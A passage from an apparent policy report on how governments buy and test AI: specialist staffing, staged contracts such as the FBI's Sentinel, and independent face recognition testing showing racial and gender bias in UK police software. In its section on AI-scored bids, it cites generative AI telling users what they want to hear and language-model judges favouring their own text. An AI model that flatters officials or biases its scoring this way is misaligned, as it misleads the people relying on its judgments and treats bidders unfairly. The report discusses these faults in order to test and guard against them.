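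The auditors also found that departments often ignore the experts they do have. Commercial teams make most decisions on digital purchases, and chief digital officers in several departments said these teams can leave them out or bring them in only after the contract is signed. To make "savings", commercial staff sometimes remove requirements that specialists included to keep a system reliable and easy to maintain. Specialists also said commercial colleagues could be reluctant to let them talk to vendors before a contract was drawn up. Hiring more specialists wouldn't fix these problems unless departments also gave them a say in purchases.

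In 2023 about 4.5% of civil servants worked in digital, data and technology jobs, less than half the private-sector share, according to UKTN's *Digital skills gap should ‘send a chill down the government’s spine’* (2023). The government wants 10% by 2030. Emran Mian, the top official at the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, put the present share at about 5% in a letter to a committee of MPs (Mian, 2026). The two counts may define the jobs differently, but if they are comparable, growth at the same rate would add about another half a point over the next three years. Mian also told the MPs that the government has no clear forecast of how many AI specialists it will need.

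### Whether better buyers get better results

Offices with skilled buyers may get better results simply because their contracts are easier. Two economics papers try to separate the effect of the buyer from the effect of what is being bought.

Decarolis, Giuffrida and colleagues (2020), in *Bureaucratic Competence and Procurement Outcomes*, studied US federal purchases of services and construction works. They used a government survey of employees to measure each office's competence, and compared it with the delays, cost overruns and renegotiations on the office's contracts. That comparison could mislead, because difficult projects might both demoralise staff and delay contracts, so the economists looked at what happened after certain employees died. A death removes skill from an office for reasons unrelated to how hard its contracts are, so if contracts then go worse, lost competence is the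 likely cause.

Offices that lost competence in this way had longer delays, larger overruns and more renegotiations. The economists estimated that if every office had been as competent as NASA, which ranked in the top tenth, delays would have fallen by 4.8 million days and overruns by $6.7 billion over the contracts they studied. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect. Some of the measured effect may come from other disruption after a colleague's death, such as grief or lost paperwork, and would fade in time.

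Best, Hjort and Szakonyi (2023), in *Individuals and Organizations as Sources of State Effectiveness*, used 16 million public purchases in Russia. They compared the prices that different officials paid for the same narrowly defined item, using officials who bought for more than one organisation and organisations that used more than one official. If Anna pays 10% less than Boris for the same printer paper when she buys for a school, and again when she buys for a hospital, the difference is probably due to Anna. If everyone pays more when buying for the hospital, it is probably due to the hospital. In simplified form:

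$$\log(\text{price}) = \text{item} + \text{official} + \text{organisation} + \text{everything else}$$

Officials and organisations together accounted for 39% of the variation in price. Buyers who paid less also did better on measures of quality, so they were not just buying worse goods.

The Russian result is harder to apply to AI. An economist can compare the price of printer paper across thousands of offices, but no two agencies buy the same fraud detector for the same claims. Someone who is good at getting a low price may not be good at noticing that a tool flags the wrong people. The American contracts are closer to AI purchases because they include services that take months to deliver and often change along the way. But that study still measured outcomes in time and money, so MiDAS would have counted as a success if it had been delivered on time and on budget.

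Neither paper measured technical expertise. Decarolis and colleagues measured general competence as employees perceived it, so their study is better evidence that well-run offices help than that hiring data scientists does. That fits the cases in this report fairly well. HealthCare.gov's contracting officer didn't know what colleagues were approving, and the Phoenix executives chose not to act on the test results they had.

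Best and colleagues also found that a common policy of favoring domestic bidders improved results only when ineffective officials applied it. The same could be true of standard contract terms. GSA's AI clause should help less effective buyers more than effective ones, who would have negotiated testing rights anyway.

Technical staff would pay for themselves by preventing even a small share of wasted spending. If an agency buys $40 million of AI a year and hires two evaluators at a full cost of $250,000 a year each, they would cover their cost by preventing 1.25% of that spending from being wasted. The $3 million that Los Angeles schools paid for their abandoned chatbot would have employed both evaluators for six years.

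### Central teams in London and Washington

A government with too few experts for every agency can put them in one place and lend them out. Britain set up its Government Digital Service in 2011 to do roughly this. In January 2025 the government merged it with the office that led digital policy and with the Incubator for AI, which builds and pilots AI tools for the public sector, including software that takes meeting minutes or analyses responses to public consultations.

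A team that builds tools also learns to judge other people's. If it has built a minute-taking tool, it knows what one costs to run and where it makes mistakes, so vendors find it harder to impress. But the Public Accounts Committee found little evidence that departments had adopted AI successfully at scale, and no systematic way to collect and share lessons from their pilots. Those lessons may never reach the next department that buys something similar, a problem GAO also found in the US.

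18F was a GSA team, founded in 2014, that built software for other agencies and helped them write contracts, charging them for its time. GSA closed it in March 2025 and dismissed roughly 90 people. Agencies that had relied on 18F lost their adviser, while an agency with its own expert would still have had someone who knew the project, at least until it made its own staff cuts.

Technical skill doesn't guarantee candour either. Login.gov, which came out of the same part of GSA, lets people sign in to many government websites with one account. GSA told other agencies that Login.gov met a federal identity standard that requires comparing the person with their identity document, for example by matching a selfie to the photo. In *GSA Misled Customers on Login.gov's Compliance with Digital Identity Standards* (2023), GSA's inspector general found that Login.gov had never made such a comparison.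 GSA had billed agencies more than $10 million for services that did not meet the standard.

The agencies that bought Login.gov seem to have trusted a claim from another part of government more than they might have trusted a company's. Checking it would have taken an afternoon. An employee could have tried to enrol with a willing colleague's documents. If the service never asked for a photo or an in-person visit, it could not have been comparing faces. Buyers should ask other agencies for the same proof they ask of vendors.

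### Where the experts should sit

A central team makes good use of scarce evaluators. Suppose 40 agencies each make one large AI purchase a year, and each needs an evaluator for three months to design the acceptance test and interpret the results. Ten people in one office could do all the work if the purchases were spread evenly over the year. If each agency hired its own evaluator, the government would need 40, and each would work on only one purchase a year and learn more slowly. If a vendor's product failed at one agency, the central team would also know before another agency bought it.

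But the central team would not know what a genuine housing claim looks like, and it would have moved on to other work by the time the tool began to drift. It may also lack power over departments. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Permanent Secretary* (2026), a summary of an earlier letter from Mian, reports that the Government Digital Service sets standards and checks on departments but does not control whom they hire or what they pay. The Public Accounts Committee doubted that the centre had enough leverage to change departments' behaviour, and suggested placing a senior Government Digital Service officer in every department to oversee digital policy and purchasing.

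The two purchases that GAO cited as good examples involved their experts closely. Maven's managers built teams of computer scientists, software engineers, testers, cybersecurity experts and product managers, who contribute to decisions throughout the purchase. For USAi, GSA's chat platform, the officials in charge of AI, privacy and cybersecurity worked closely together. Maven is one of the Pentagon's flagship AI projects, so it could probably attract people whom a state benefits office could not. The teams are also only part of why Maven improved.

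For most agencies, splitting the work with a central team seems best. The central team can design tests, keep a file on each vendor and return when contracts are up for renewal. The agency should supply the test cases, do the monthly checks and have at least one person on its own staff with both the statistical knowledge to understand the results and the seniority to stop a purchase.

### Pay and turnover

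The Public Accounts Committee reported, as the government's own review had, that civil service pay for digital staff is not competitive with the private sector. Britain has a special pay framework for these jobs, which 36 organisations have adopted. Officials estimate that departments could save £105.5 million a year by using it to replace temporary contract workers with permanent staff. But departments can't always avoid temporary workers, because headcount limits may stop them from hiring a permanent specialist even when they have the money. These limits are a silly way to save money, and they are especially bad for evaluation, because a contractor who leaves after six months takes away the knowledge of how the system was tested.

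The US has tried to compete on pay for short-term hires. In December 2025 the Trump administration announced the US Tech Force, which would bring about 1,000 technologists, mostly early in their careers, into agencies for two years at salaries of roughly $150,000 to $200,000. Technology companies agreed to take part and to consider the participants for jobs afterward. These terms may attract people who would never make a career in government, and they would arrive with recent knowledge of the products.

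A two-year Tech Force term is short for this work, though. An ordinary contract can take two years to award, so someone who joined to help write the requirements could leave as the vendor started work, before the acceptance test. Tech Force members would be more useful on quick purchases, or if they joined long ones midway. Evaluators also have a conflict of interest if they hope to work next for a company whose product they are judging. Agencies can manage this by keeping them off work involving particular vendors, but there are only a handful of large AI companies, so those evaluators may have little left to evaluate.

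An agency can reduce its exposure to turnover by employing more than one specialist. If each specialist has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, a lone expert has about a 41% chance of remaining after four years. With three, the chance that at least one remains is about 79%, assuming that they leave independently. The IRS case shows that this assumption can fail badly. When a government removes the whole team at once, the agency has only its written records, if it kept any.

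Training existing staff is cheaper than hiring specialists, and existing staff are less likely to leave for an AI company. Britain's Get Tech Certified programme attracted 10,000 learners and produced 1,132 certificates in its first three months. Mian describes the training as "vendor-led", and a vendor's course on its own product is likely to teach more about its features than its failures. The city officials Johnson and colleagues interviewed had also learned about AI largely from salespeople. A more useful course for buyers might take a day and a half and have them score 200 of their own agency's cases, calculate the precision and write down a pass mark.

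### Letting AI judge the bids

Agencies short of experts are starting to use AI for some evaluation work, and the Defense Department has warned bidders that it may do so. George Mason University's *AI in Government Source Selection* (2026) lists possible uses, such as finding places where a proposal doesn't answer the solicitation or contradicts itself, and warns that choosing a vendor involves more than processing documents.

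No federal purchasing rule governs how agencies may use AI in evaluating bids. In October 2026 industry representatives and lawyers asked the council that writes those rules to set standards, according to Federal News Network's *Industry, legal experts urge FAR Council to set standards for AI* (2026). Vendors, however, may already have to disclose their own use of AI. Wording from the Department of Commerce (2026) requires a vendor to disclose which AI tools it used to prepare a quote, what they contributed and how people checked the result. The department may reject a quote without this disclosure. It would be reasonable for agencies to give vendors the same information about the AI they use to evaluate bids.

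Burr & Forman's *Should the Government Use AI Tools to Evaluate Contract Proposals?*, a law firm's article, argues against using generative AI for such critical work because it invents plausible facts and tells users what they want to hear. The article also warns that an agency may be unable to document the independent judgment that purchasing rules require. Contractors who lose bids are likely clients of the firm, so it has reason to look for grounds to challenge awards. But generative AI does have both faults, and the second is a problem in purchasing because an official who already favours one vendor may get a summary that agrees.

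Models have improved quickly, so objections based on older systems may be out of date. But researchers have found that language models used as judges tend to favour text they wrote themselves. The strength of this bias differs between models and tasks, and it may be weak for bids. If it is strong, a company that wrote its proposal with the same model the agency uses for scoring would have an advantage. If the bias added four points out of 100, for example, a bid worth 79 would beat one worth 82.

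An agency can test for this problem before relying on the scores. It could take 30 old proposals, have the model rewrite each one without changing any facts, check the rewrites, and ask the model to score both versions. If wording made no difference, the rewritten version should score higher about half the time. If it scored higher 24 times out of 30, which would happen by luck less than one time in a thousand, the agency would know that the scores partly depended on wording.

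AI is more useful where a person can check the answer. A programme manager who doesn't know what an R-squared is can ask a model to explain it and suggest what to ask the vendor next. A model can write the code that runs 5,000 test cases through a product and calculate how many cases the test needs. Purchasing officials at the IRS worried that a keyword search would miss contracts that involve AI but don't use the term. A language model could read the thousands of unchecked documents and pick out descriptions of face matching or automated scoring, and a clerk could confirm each one in a few minutes.

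Those uses reduce the number of specialists an agency needs, but the agency still has to decide how many wrongly accused claimants to accept for each fraud caught, and someone still needs the authority to reject a system. The agency also has to be careful about whose model it uses. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sell to the US government, so using one company's model to compare the three creates a conflict of interest.

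## Buying in stages

An official with the authority to reject a system will find that authority easier to use before the agency has paid for most of the system. In a staged contract, the buyer splits the purchase into small steps and pays for each one only if the one before it passed a test. Staging takes several forms:

- In paid pilots, the agency gives several vendors small contracts to try their products on the same work. It then offers a larger contract to the best of them, or to nobody.
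- In modular contracts, the agency divides a large system into parts that can work separately and buys them one at a time, possibly from different vendors. A benefits agency might start with software that reads scanned letters, and order a fraud detector only once that software works.
- In a prototype agreement with an option to continue, a vendor builds a trial version, and the agency can then order the full version without starting a new purchase.

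### How payment follows a test

An option lets the buyer order the next step at a price agreed in advance but does not oblige it to. With options, a $10 million contract for a fraud detector could look like this:

| Stage | Price | What the vendor does | What must happen before the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past claims | $1 million | Sets up the tool and runs it on claims with known answers | It flags at least 80% of frauds and no more than 2% of honest claims |
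| One region | $2 million | Scores live claims for three months alongside the existing method | It meets the same limits, and staff keep up with the alerts |
| Whole country | $7 million | Runs the tool everywhere | The agency starts its monthly checks |

The vendor keeps the first $1 million even if the tool fails. If the agency paid only for success, small companies could not afford to take part, and any vendor would have a strong reason to dispute the result.

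The contract should also name the official who will decide whether to continue, and the date of that decision. Otherwise the agency will tend to continue by default, because officials have to justify stopping and usually don't have to justify continuing. The agency also has to keep its existing method running until the last test. Canada's government made this very difficult by cutting its pay advisors before it launched the Phoenix pay system.

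### What staging is worth

Suppose a system costs $10 million and has a 40% chance of working. It saves the agency $20 million if it works and nothing if it doesn't, so the expected savings are $8 million. An agency that buys it outright therefore loses $2 million on average.

Now let the agency spend $1 million of the price on a pilot, and the other $9 million only if the system passes. If $s$ is the share of working systems that pass the pilot and $f$ is the share of useless ones that pass, the average gain in millions of dollars is

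$$0.4 \times s \times (20 - 9) - 0.6 \times f \times 9 - 1$$

| Approach | Working systems that pass | Useless systems that pass | Average result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy outright | No test | No test | Loses $2.0 million |
| Perfect pilot | 100% | 0% | Gains $3.4 million |
| Fallible pilot | 90% | 30% | Gains $1.3 million |
| Pilot that passes everything | 100% | 100% | Loses $2.0 million |

The value of buying in stages depends on how well the agency can test the systems. If a pilot passes 90% of working systems, it has to fail at least 45% of the useless ones, or the agency would do better to buy nothing.

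Useless systems are much more likely to pass a small test than a large one. Suppose a good fraud detector catches 90% of frauds, a useless one catches 70%, which is no better than the existing method, and the pass mark is 80%. About 24% of useless detectors would pass a pilot with 20 frauds by luck, but only about 2% would pass one with 100. The larger pilot raises the average gain from $1.9 million to $3.3 million, so the agency could reasonably pay up to $1.4 million to test on the extra 80 frauds.

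The value of piloting several vendors also depends on how accurate the test is. If three vendors each have an independent 40% chance of offering a working system, a perfect test will find at least one 78% of the time, and piloting all three rather than just one raises the average gain from $3.4 million to $5.6 million. But with the fallible pilot, the average gain falls from $1.3 million to $0.9 million, because the two extra pilots cost $2 million and a third of the systems that pass are still useless. An agency that picked the highest scorer instead of any vendor that passed would do somewhat better. However, the vendors' chances may not be independent at all if their products use the same underlying model.

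Staging can be a mistake when the buyer is already nearly sure the product works. If a product has a 95% chance of working, buying outright gains $9 million on average. Using the fallible pilot first gains only about $8.3 million, because one working system in ten fails the pilot.

### Project Maven and USAi

Officials told GAO that after the trouble with Maven's vague first contracts, they gave relatively small contracts to several AI vendors to test their products before making larger purchases. They are also writing metrics and performance requirements for the models into follow-on contracts. The team plans its work weekly and delivers in 90-day cycles, which gives it four chances a year to stop paying a vendor that isn't performing.

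This order is right for a buyer that doesn't yet know what it can ask for, because the small contracts show what the products can do and the later ones can require it. But the account comes from the people who run Maven, and GAO gives no test scores or prices. It would be especially useful to know how many vendors failed a trial, because if none did, the trials probably weren't much of a test.

GSA does something similar for USAi, its chat platform for agencies. GSA officials told GAO that they test several products for reliability before awarding contracts longer than a year. They also want to pay for usage instead of buying a licence for every employee, since they expect most employees to use the platform only lightly. Usage pricing limits the agency's losses without formal stages, because the bill falls if staff stop using the tool. It does not protect the agency from a tool that staff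 like but that is often wrong.

### The FBI's two attempts

Staging has a longer record in conventional IT. After the September 11, 2001, attacks, the FBI set out to replace its obsolete case files with a new system, the Virtual Case File. The FBI abandoned the project in March 2005 after three years and $170 million, according to the Department of Justice Office of the Inspector General's *The Federal Bureau of Investigation's Pre-Acquisition Planning* (2006). The Niskanen Center's *Sentinel or the case of the high price of technical delivery risk* describes a single vendor working to a rigid plan, with little involvement from the agents who would use the system. The Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit II* attributes the failure to poorly defined design requirements, immature processes for managing IT investments, and poor continuity and oversight by managers.

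The FBI bought the replacement, Sentinel, in stages. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General reported that in March 2006 the FBI gave Lockheed Martin a $57 million order for Phase 1, with options worth $248 million for three more phases and for running the system. The FBI had therefore committed less than a fifth of the contract's value and could stop after Phase 1.

Phase 1 shows how a buyer can lose much of that protection, because a phase will nearly always pass if its unfinished work can be moved to the next one. The DOJ Office of the Inspector General's *Sentinel Audit III* found that the project had moved some requirements to later phases, had not tied every deliverable to a requirement, and had shifted some costs from Lockheed Martin's budget to the FBI's own project office. The FBI held the company to a revised budget, but that budget drew on $2 million meant for award fees (bonuses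 for good performance). The auditors warned that Sentinel might cost more than expected.

The FBI eventually used its power to stop, ordering Lockheed Martin to halt work in July 2010. Two months later, it announced that it would manage the last two phases itself using Agile development, in which a team builds and tests software in short cycles. According to the DOJ Office of the Inspector General, the FBI estimated that this would cost $32.6 million and be finished by September 2011. That would have kept the whole project within a revised budget of $451 million.

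The FBI's Sentinel case management system was supposed to cost at most $425 million and be ready by 2009, according to InformationWeek's *FBI Sentinel Case Management System Actually Over Budget*. Wikipedia's *Sentinel (FBI)* says that the whole agency was using it by July 1, 2012, and that it came in under budget. The two sources may disagree about whether it went over budget because they use different budgets. In a 2014 audit that Wikipedia cites, only 42% of the employees surveyed said they often found what they needed with Sentinel's search function.

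Sentinel was about three years late and had a weak search tool, but it gave the FBI a system it could use, after the bureau had spent $170 million on the Virtual Case File without getting one. Staging probably deserves only part of the credit. InformationWeek reports that Chad Fulgham, the FBI's chief information officer, who had come from the bank Lehman Brothers, hired a former colleague as chief technology officer and took control of the project from Lockheed Martin. Without people able to finish the work, the FBI could have stopped the contract but would have had to look for another vendor.

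### California's child welfare system

California has spent longer on one system than the FBI spent on both of its attempts. Its social workers record abuse reports, investigations and foster placements in software from 1997 that does not meet federal requirements. The state approved a replacement, CWS-CARES, in 2013. *Subcommittee No. 3 Agenda* (California Senate Budget Subcommittee No. 3, 2026) puts the approved cost at $1.7 billion, $1.3 billion more than in 2013. By then, the completion date had moved from September 2017 to October 2026. The state has officially revised the plan six times, raising the cost each time.

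Officials expected the sixth plan to be different. Adam Dondro, who ran the state office in charge, told legislators that with vendors and contracts in place the state would finally have "numbers and timelines that we could count on", according to a transcript published by CalMatters.

The project has many features of a staged purchase. Its first version is divided into 37 milestones, each covering a function such as investigations or adoptions. A few functions from earlier attempts are already in use. In 2025, after the project had spent less than its budget two years in a row, the legislature withheld 10% of the funding. It also made spending conditional on approval from the state's Department of Technology, and any extra money conditional on satisfactory progress.

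By June 2026, 16 of the 37 milestones were still open, although all had been due by January. The Department of Technology rated the project "red". The state nevertheless approved $357.3 million for 2026–27, including $228.7 million for 14 contractors.

California could hardly have refused, and a stage gate does little good when the buyer will be penalized for stopping the project. The federal government pays half the cost of developing a compliant system, and the state could face large repayments and penalties if the system is late. The state also can't claim federal money for services that keep children out of foster care until the new system is running.

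The same pressure eliminated the best test, a pilot in which five counties would have switched over completely in August 2026, ahead of the rest. The subcommittee's agenda says that the federal government rejected the pilot. CWDS's *Strategic Adjustment for CWS-CARES Readiness* (2025), a notice from the state's project team, says that the pilot would have delayed the launch until after the available funding ended. Instead, staff in all 58 counties tried the system in a simulation that used copies of real cases.

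The simulation did find faults. Counties reported missing or inaccurate referrals, contact logs and placement records, according to CWDS's *CWS-CARES Public Library*, and the project team has fixed hundreds of defects since July. Marin County's *August 17 Letter to State Budget Committees* (2026) said active cases were showing up as closed and asked for a delay of six to eight months. The association of county welfare directors had already told the legislature that an October launch was incompatible with child safety.

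It was much less clear what the state would do with these results. In August, about ten weeks before the planned launch, the Senate subcommittee's agenda included a question for officials about what criteria they would use to decide whether the system was ready. In September the project's board postponed the launch by six weeks, to December 7, 2026, to allow more time for stability and training (CWDS's *Important Update* (2026)). The complete first version is now due on May 1, 2027, so counties will start using an unfinished system.

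A simulation also can't show what happens when a hotline call depends on the software. In a five-county pilot, a serious failure would have affected five counties while the other 53 kept using the old system.

None of this shows that staging caused the delays. An undivided contract might have lost more money, as the Virtual Case File did, and building a custom system for 58 counties is much harder than trying out an AI service. But California split the work into steps without being free to stop after a bad one, so the steps gave it little more than warnings.

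### From pilot to full use

Even a successful pilot can lose most of its value if the full purchase is delayed. Senior VA leaders told GAO that the slow award process also keeps many agencies from moving quickly from pilot to production. Suppose the $20 million system saves $4 million a year for five years and is then obsolete. If the agency waits two years between the pilot and the full purchase, the savings fall to $12 million, and the perfect pilot's average gain falls from $3.4 million to $0.2 million.

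Some pilots drag on because nobody wants to call them failures. To prevent this, the tool should switch off on a set date unless the named official has signed for the next stage. Staff who rely on the tool will complain, but this will force a decision.

Other transaction agreements partly address the gap between pilot and production, since the Defense Department can use them for research, prototypes and, under certain conditions, follow-on production. In July 2025 it signed such agreements with four leading AI companies, each with a ceiling of $200 million. A ceiling is the most the department may spend, so it can still stop early. These agreements can also attract companies that avoid government work because of slow awards, special accounting systems or government claims on their intellectual property. Not every agency can use them, and Homeland Security's authority to do so lapsed in October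 2024.

These agreements are less transparent than ordinary contracts, and GAO has found that they carry a risk of reduced accountability. They can lack standard protections, such as the clauses that let the government examine a contractor's costs, and an agency with few technical staff could easily leave out the right to test as well. Outsiders may also be unable to tell whether the department continued with a vendor because its prototype passed or because stopping was awkward.

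OMB says that agencies may need more transparency when they buy high-impact AI, so an agreement of this kind, which reduces transparency, seems a poor choice for a system that decides benefit claims. For less sensitive systems, the department could restore much of that transparency by publishing the pass mark and the result each time it moves from a prototype to production.

### Depending on the pilot vendor

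By the end of a pilot, the vendor has connected its product to the agency's systems and knows its data, while a rival would have to start over. Unless the price of the next stage is already fixed, the vendor can ask for more. In the example above, the perfect pilot's average gain is $3.4 million because the remaining price is $9 million. If the vendor raises that price to $14 million after passing, the average gain falls to $1.4 million, and at $17.5 million it is zero.

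The agency can avoid this by agreeing on the later prices while vendors are still competing, as the FBI did with Sentinel's options. It should treat them as maximum prices in case AI prices fall. Keeping a second vendor in the pilot also helps, though it costs another $1 million. Officials who run more established AI projects told GAO that the government should prioritize owning its data over acquiring algorithms, which makes sense here because the next vendor can use the data.

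A pilot can also give a misleading idea of running costs. Officials at the Army's Project Linchpin, which builds shared AI infrastructure, said that buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the computing needed to keep it running. A pilot that reads 5,000 letters at 40 cents each costs only $2,000, a bill that is unlikely to get much scrutiny. At two million letters a year, the same tool costs $800,000. The agency should record the cost per case during the pilot and ask how it would change at full volume.

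Some officials who manage the most sophisticated systems in GAO's sample said that the quality of a vendor's service affects results more than the quality of its model. A test on past cases does not measure service. During the regional stage, the agency could report a real fault and time how long the vendor takes to fix it, though the vendor will probably be at its fastest while it hopes to win the larger contract.

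## Testing by independent bodies

An agency that can't afford to test several vendors may be able to use a test that somebody else has run. Independent testing is testing by a body that neither sells the system nor depends on the vendor. It suits products that many governments buy, since one good test can serve all of them. Governments arrange it in several ways:

| Arrangement | Example | Who pays | Who picks the test data | Who sees the results |
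|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government laboratory, open test | The US test of face recognition software | The government | The laboratory | Everyone |
| Government laboratory, commissioned test | The UK test of police face recognition | The department that orders it | The laboratory, using photos from the police | The department, which decides when to publish |
| Shared test platform | GSA's tests of the models on USAi | The agency that runs the platform | The same agency | That agency and any others it tells |
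| Accredited private assessor | FedRAMP, which clears cloud services for US agencies | The vendor | The assessor, following government security rules | The vendor and government reviewers |
| Public specialist institute | The UK AI Security Institute | The government | The institute | The institute, the developer and, if it publishes, everyone |

The private assessor does not really fit the definition, because it depends on the vendor for its fee.

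### How NIST tests face recognition

Outside testing is most developed for face recognition. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) runs an ongoing test, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation, formerly part of the Face Recognition Vendor Test. One update included the first entries from two companies and new software from half a dozen others, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*.

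A developer sends NIST its finished software, and NIST runs it on its own computers. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test Ongoing Frequently Asked Questions*, set out the rules, several of which make cheating harder:

- NIST first checks that the software gives the same outputs on its machines as on the developer's. The sample photos for this step may not resemble the test photos, so they are little use for practice.
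- The software may not learn from the test photos or contact any server. If NIST catches it trying to make contact, NIST stops all of that organisation's tests and deletes its reports.
- A developer can normally enter only once every four months, partly so that it can't keep adjusting its software to the test data.
- NIST publishes the results and reissues its reports as new algorithms finish, so buyers can compare them.

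An agency's own acceptance test should likewise use data the vendor has never seen and limit retakes. NIST also has photos that few agencies could collect. According to *50 Years of Automated Face Recognition* (2025), they include mugshots, visa application photos and images from border kiosks, none of them public.

NIST tests face recognition software on two tasks. In verification, the software compares two photos to determine whether they show the same person, as at a passport gate. NIST fixes the rate of false matches and measures how often the software rejects two photos of the same person. In identification, the software searches a database for the person in a photo. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) measures how often a search misses someone who is in the database, and how often a search for someone who isn't there returns a person anyway.

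A good score on verification can mislead a buyer who wants identification. Software that wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers may be good enough for a passport gate. Searching 19 million photos for one face takes 19 million comparisons, so at the same error rate it would return about 190 strangers.

Identification results also depend on the size of the database, the number of candidates the software may return, and the threshold, which is the lowest similarity score at which the software returns a photo. Without a threshold, the software returns its best candidates even when the right person isn't in the database, and an investigator has to sort through them.

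### What a top ranking leaves out

IDEMIA Public Security (2026), which sells face recognition to governments, advertises that it came first in most of NIST's identification scenarios, including a search among 12 million people. This is better evidence than most of what vendors write on AI FactSheets because the vendor did not choose the photos or run the test, but a buyer still needs to find out much more.

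NIST ranks algorithms, but a buyer uses a whole system. An early report hosted by NIST describes a scenario evaluation, which tests the camera and lighting as well as the software. Even in that test, the vendors chose the equipment they would normally recommend. A police force that searches with stills from a shop's old security camera will probably get worse results than either test suggests. The ranking also doesn't show which threshold the force should use or how well its officers will judge the candidate matches.

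Some products have no ranking. *A Rapid Test for Accuracy and Bias of Face Recognition Technology* (2025) points out that not every vendor enters NIST's tests and that NIST does not test cloud services, through which many agencies now buy AI. The paper offers a method that compares several cloud services on public photos without hand labelling, by estimating from the data which photos show the same person. Labelling the photos by hand to check the method took more than a month.

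Under the 2019 rules, NIST runs only a developer's two newest algorithms on all its current tests. If an agency uses a five-year-old version, the published score may be for a newer one.

### The UK test of the police database

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's measurement institute, has tested algorithms that police already used. It examined NEC's software for London's Metropolitan Police, with funding from the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing (National Physical Laboratory, 2023).

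The laboratory then tested the Cognitec software that British police forces use to search the Police National Database. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), the database has about 19 million custody photos, and forces run about 25,000 searches a month, typically with a photo of an unknown suspect from a security camera, phone or doorbell. The Home Office had last upgraded the search in 2021. According to Wilding and Boffey's *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology*, the Home Office's own tests in 2022 had already found more false matches for women than for men.

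The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025) used photos of 401 volunteers, either police cadets or people from acting and extras agencies. The testers put these among about 180,000 real custody photos, split equally between Asian, Black and white men and women. They ran 3,513 searches for people who were in this database and 3,914 for people who were not. With no minimum match score, the software ranked the right person first in 3,510 of the 3,513 searches.

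The problems appeared in the searches for people who weren't there. The last four columns show how often those searches returned somebody anyway:

| Threshold | Right person found | Wrong person returned, all searches | White | Black | Black women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 91.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 97.4% | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 0.80 | 99.0% | 2.7% | 0.04% | 5.5% | 9.9% |
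| 0.75 | 99.5% | 13.1% | 2.4% | 23.7% | 38.5% |
| 0.70 | 99.8% | 32.6% | 11.6% | 51.0% | 71.6% |

At a threshold of 0.80, a search for a white woman had a 0.1% chance of returning a wrong person, and a search for a Black woman was about 100 times as likely to do so. Raising the threshold to 0.85 would remove more than 90% of the wrong results and lose 1.6% of the right ones. That trade-off seems worthwhile, at least on these photos.

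A false match harms somebody in the database, usually of the same ethnicity and sex as the person in the submitted photo, because police may now suspect them. If police searched for people in the same proportions as they arrest them, Black women would be about 1% of the people searched for but 9% of the wrong top candidates at a threshold of 0.70. White men would be 69% of the people searched for and 29% of the wrong top candidates. The laboratory also warns that the choice of whom to search for can affect this mix more than the algorithm does, and no vendor can fix that.

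The test database was also less than a hundredth the size of the real one. If every extra photo were equally likely to cause a false match, the 0.2% error rate at 0.85 would rise to about 19% with 19 million photos. The true figure is probably lower, since errors tend to involve the same faces repeatedly and most of the people police arrest are white men, whom the software confuses least. Still, a police force can't read its own error rate from the table.

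### What the police and the Home Office did next

Police chiefs learned of the bias in September 2024, according to Wilding and Boffey, who obtained documents from the National Police Chiefs' Council. The council ordered a higher threshold, which greatly reduced the bias but also cut the share of searches that returned a possible match from 56% to 14%. Forces complained that they were getting fewer leads, and the council reversed the decision the following month.

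This fall is much bigger than the laboratory's results would suggest if most of the matches were right. Even at 0.90, the software found 92% of the people in the test database. Either most of the lost results were wrong people and the forces gave up little, or police photos are so much worse than the test photos that true matches get low scores, and the forces gave up a lot.

The second explanation is plausible. The laboratory's photos were in focus and mostly well posed. *Accuracy and Fairness of Facial Recognition Technology in Low-Quality Police Images* (2025), an experiment with synthetic faces, found that blur, turned heads and low resolution reduce accuracy, and reduce it more for some groups than others. It also found that false matches were most likely when the photo looked ideal. The laboratory's test may therefore overstate wrong matches and understate missed ones. Police could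 check this by repeating the searches from a few hundred solved cases, in which they know who the suspect was, at both thresholds. An agency that gives up a safeguard because it loses too many leads should at least know how many of those leads were real.

Ministers learned of the bias in October 2024, and the laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025, a minister, Lord Hanson, told Parliament (Parallel Parliament's *Biometrics* (2025)). The public did not learn of the bias until the Home Office published the report on December 4, 2025. At 25,000 searches a month, police ran about 350,000 searches between October 2024 and publication. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which regulates the use of personal data, had been in regular contact with the Home Office but learned of the bias only the week before its public statement, according to the ICO's *Statement on the National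 Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025).

NIST publishes on its own authority, so the vendors it tests can't delay a bad result. A department that pays for a private report can delay it, even if the laboratory is independent. Contracts for commissioned tests should therefore set a publication date.

The Home Office handled the replacement better, testing the bidders and then having the winner tested again, as a competent buyer should. It chose Idemia's algorithm in an open competition, judging bidders partly on how their algorithms performed in its own test environment. According to the Home Office, the National Physical Laboratory then tested the winner and found settings that combined high accuracy with no significant difference between groups.

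The Home Office's *Stronger laws for police using facial recognition technology* (2026) describes the new algorithm as "without bias", but the test can't show that. In the Cognitec test, the gap at 0.85 between Black women (1.2%) and white women (zero) was also not statistically significant. The volunteers included only 60 Black women, so such a test could easily miss a real difference of that size.

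The department had planned to test the new algorithm in early 2026, but in November it said that forces could begin using it in 2027. Police will therefore probably have used the old one for more than two years after their chiefs learned of the bias.

### The human check that the test left out

In the meantime, the Home Office has relied on people to guard against the bias. A trained operator must look at the candidates, and an investigating officer must then review any match and look for other evidence. The National Physical Laboratory measured the bias but excluded these checks from its test.

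Suppose that 10,000 of the 25,000 monthly searches are for people who aren't in the database, and that 2.7% of those searches return a wrong person, or 270 a month. If the operators and investigators reject 95% of these matches, about 14 innocent people come under suspicion each month. If they reject 80%, 54 do. That difference in checking has the same effect as a fourfold change in the algorithm's error rate.

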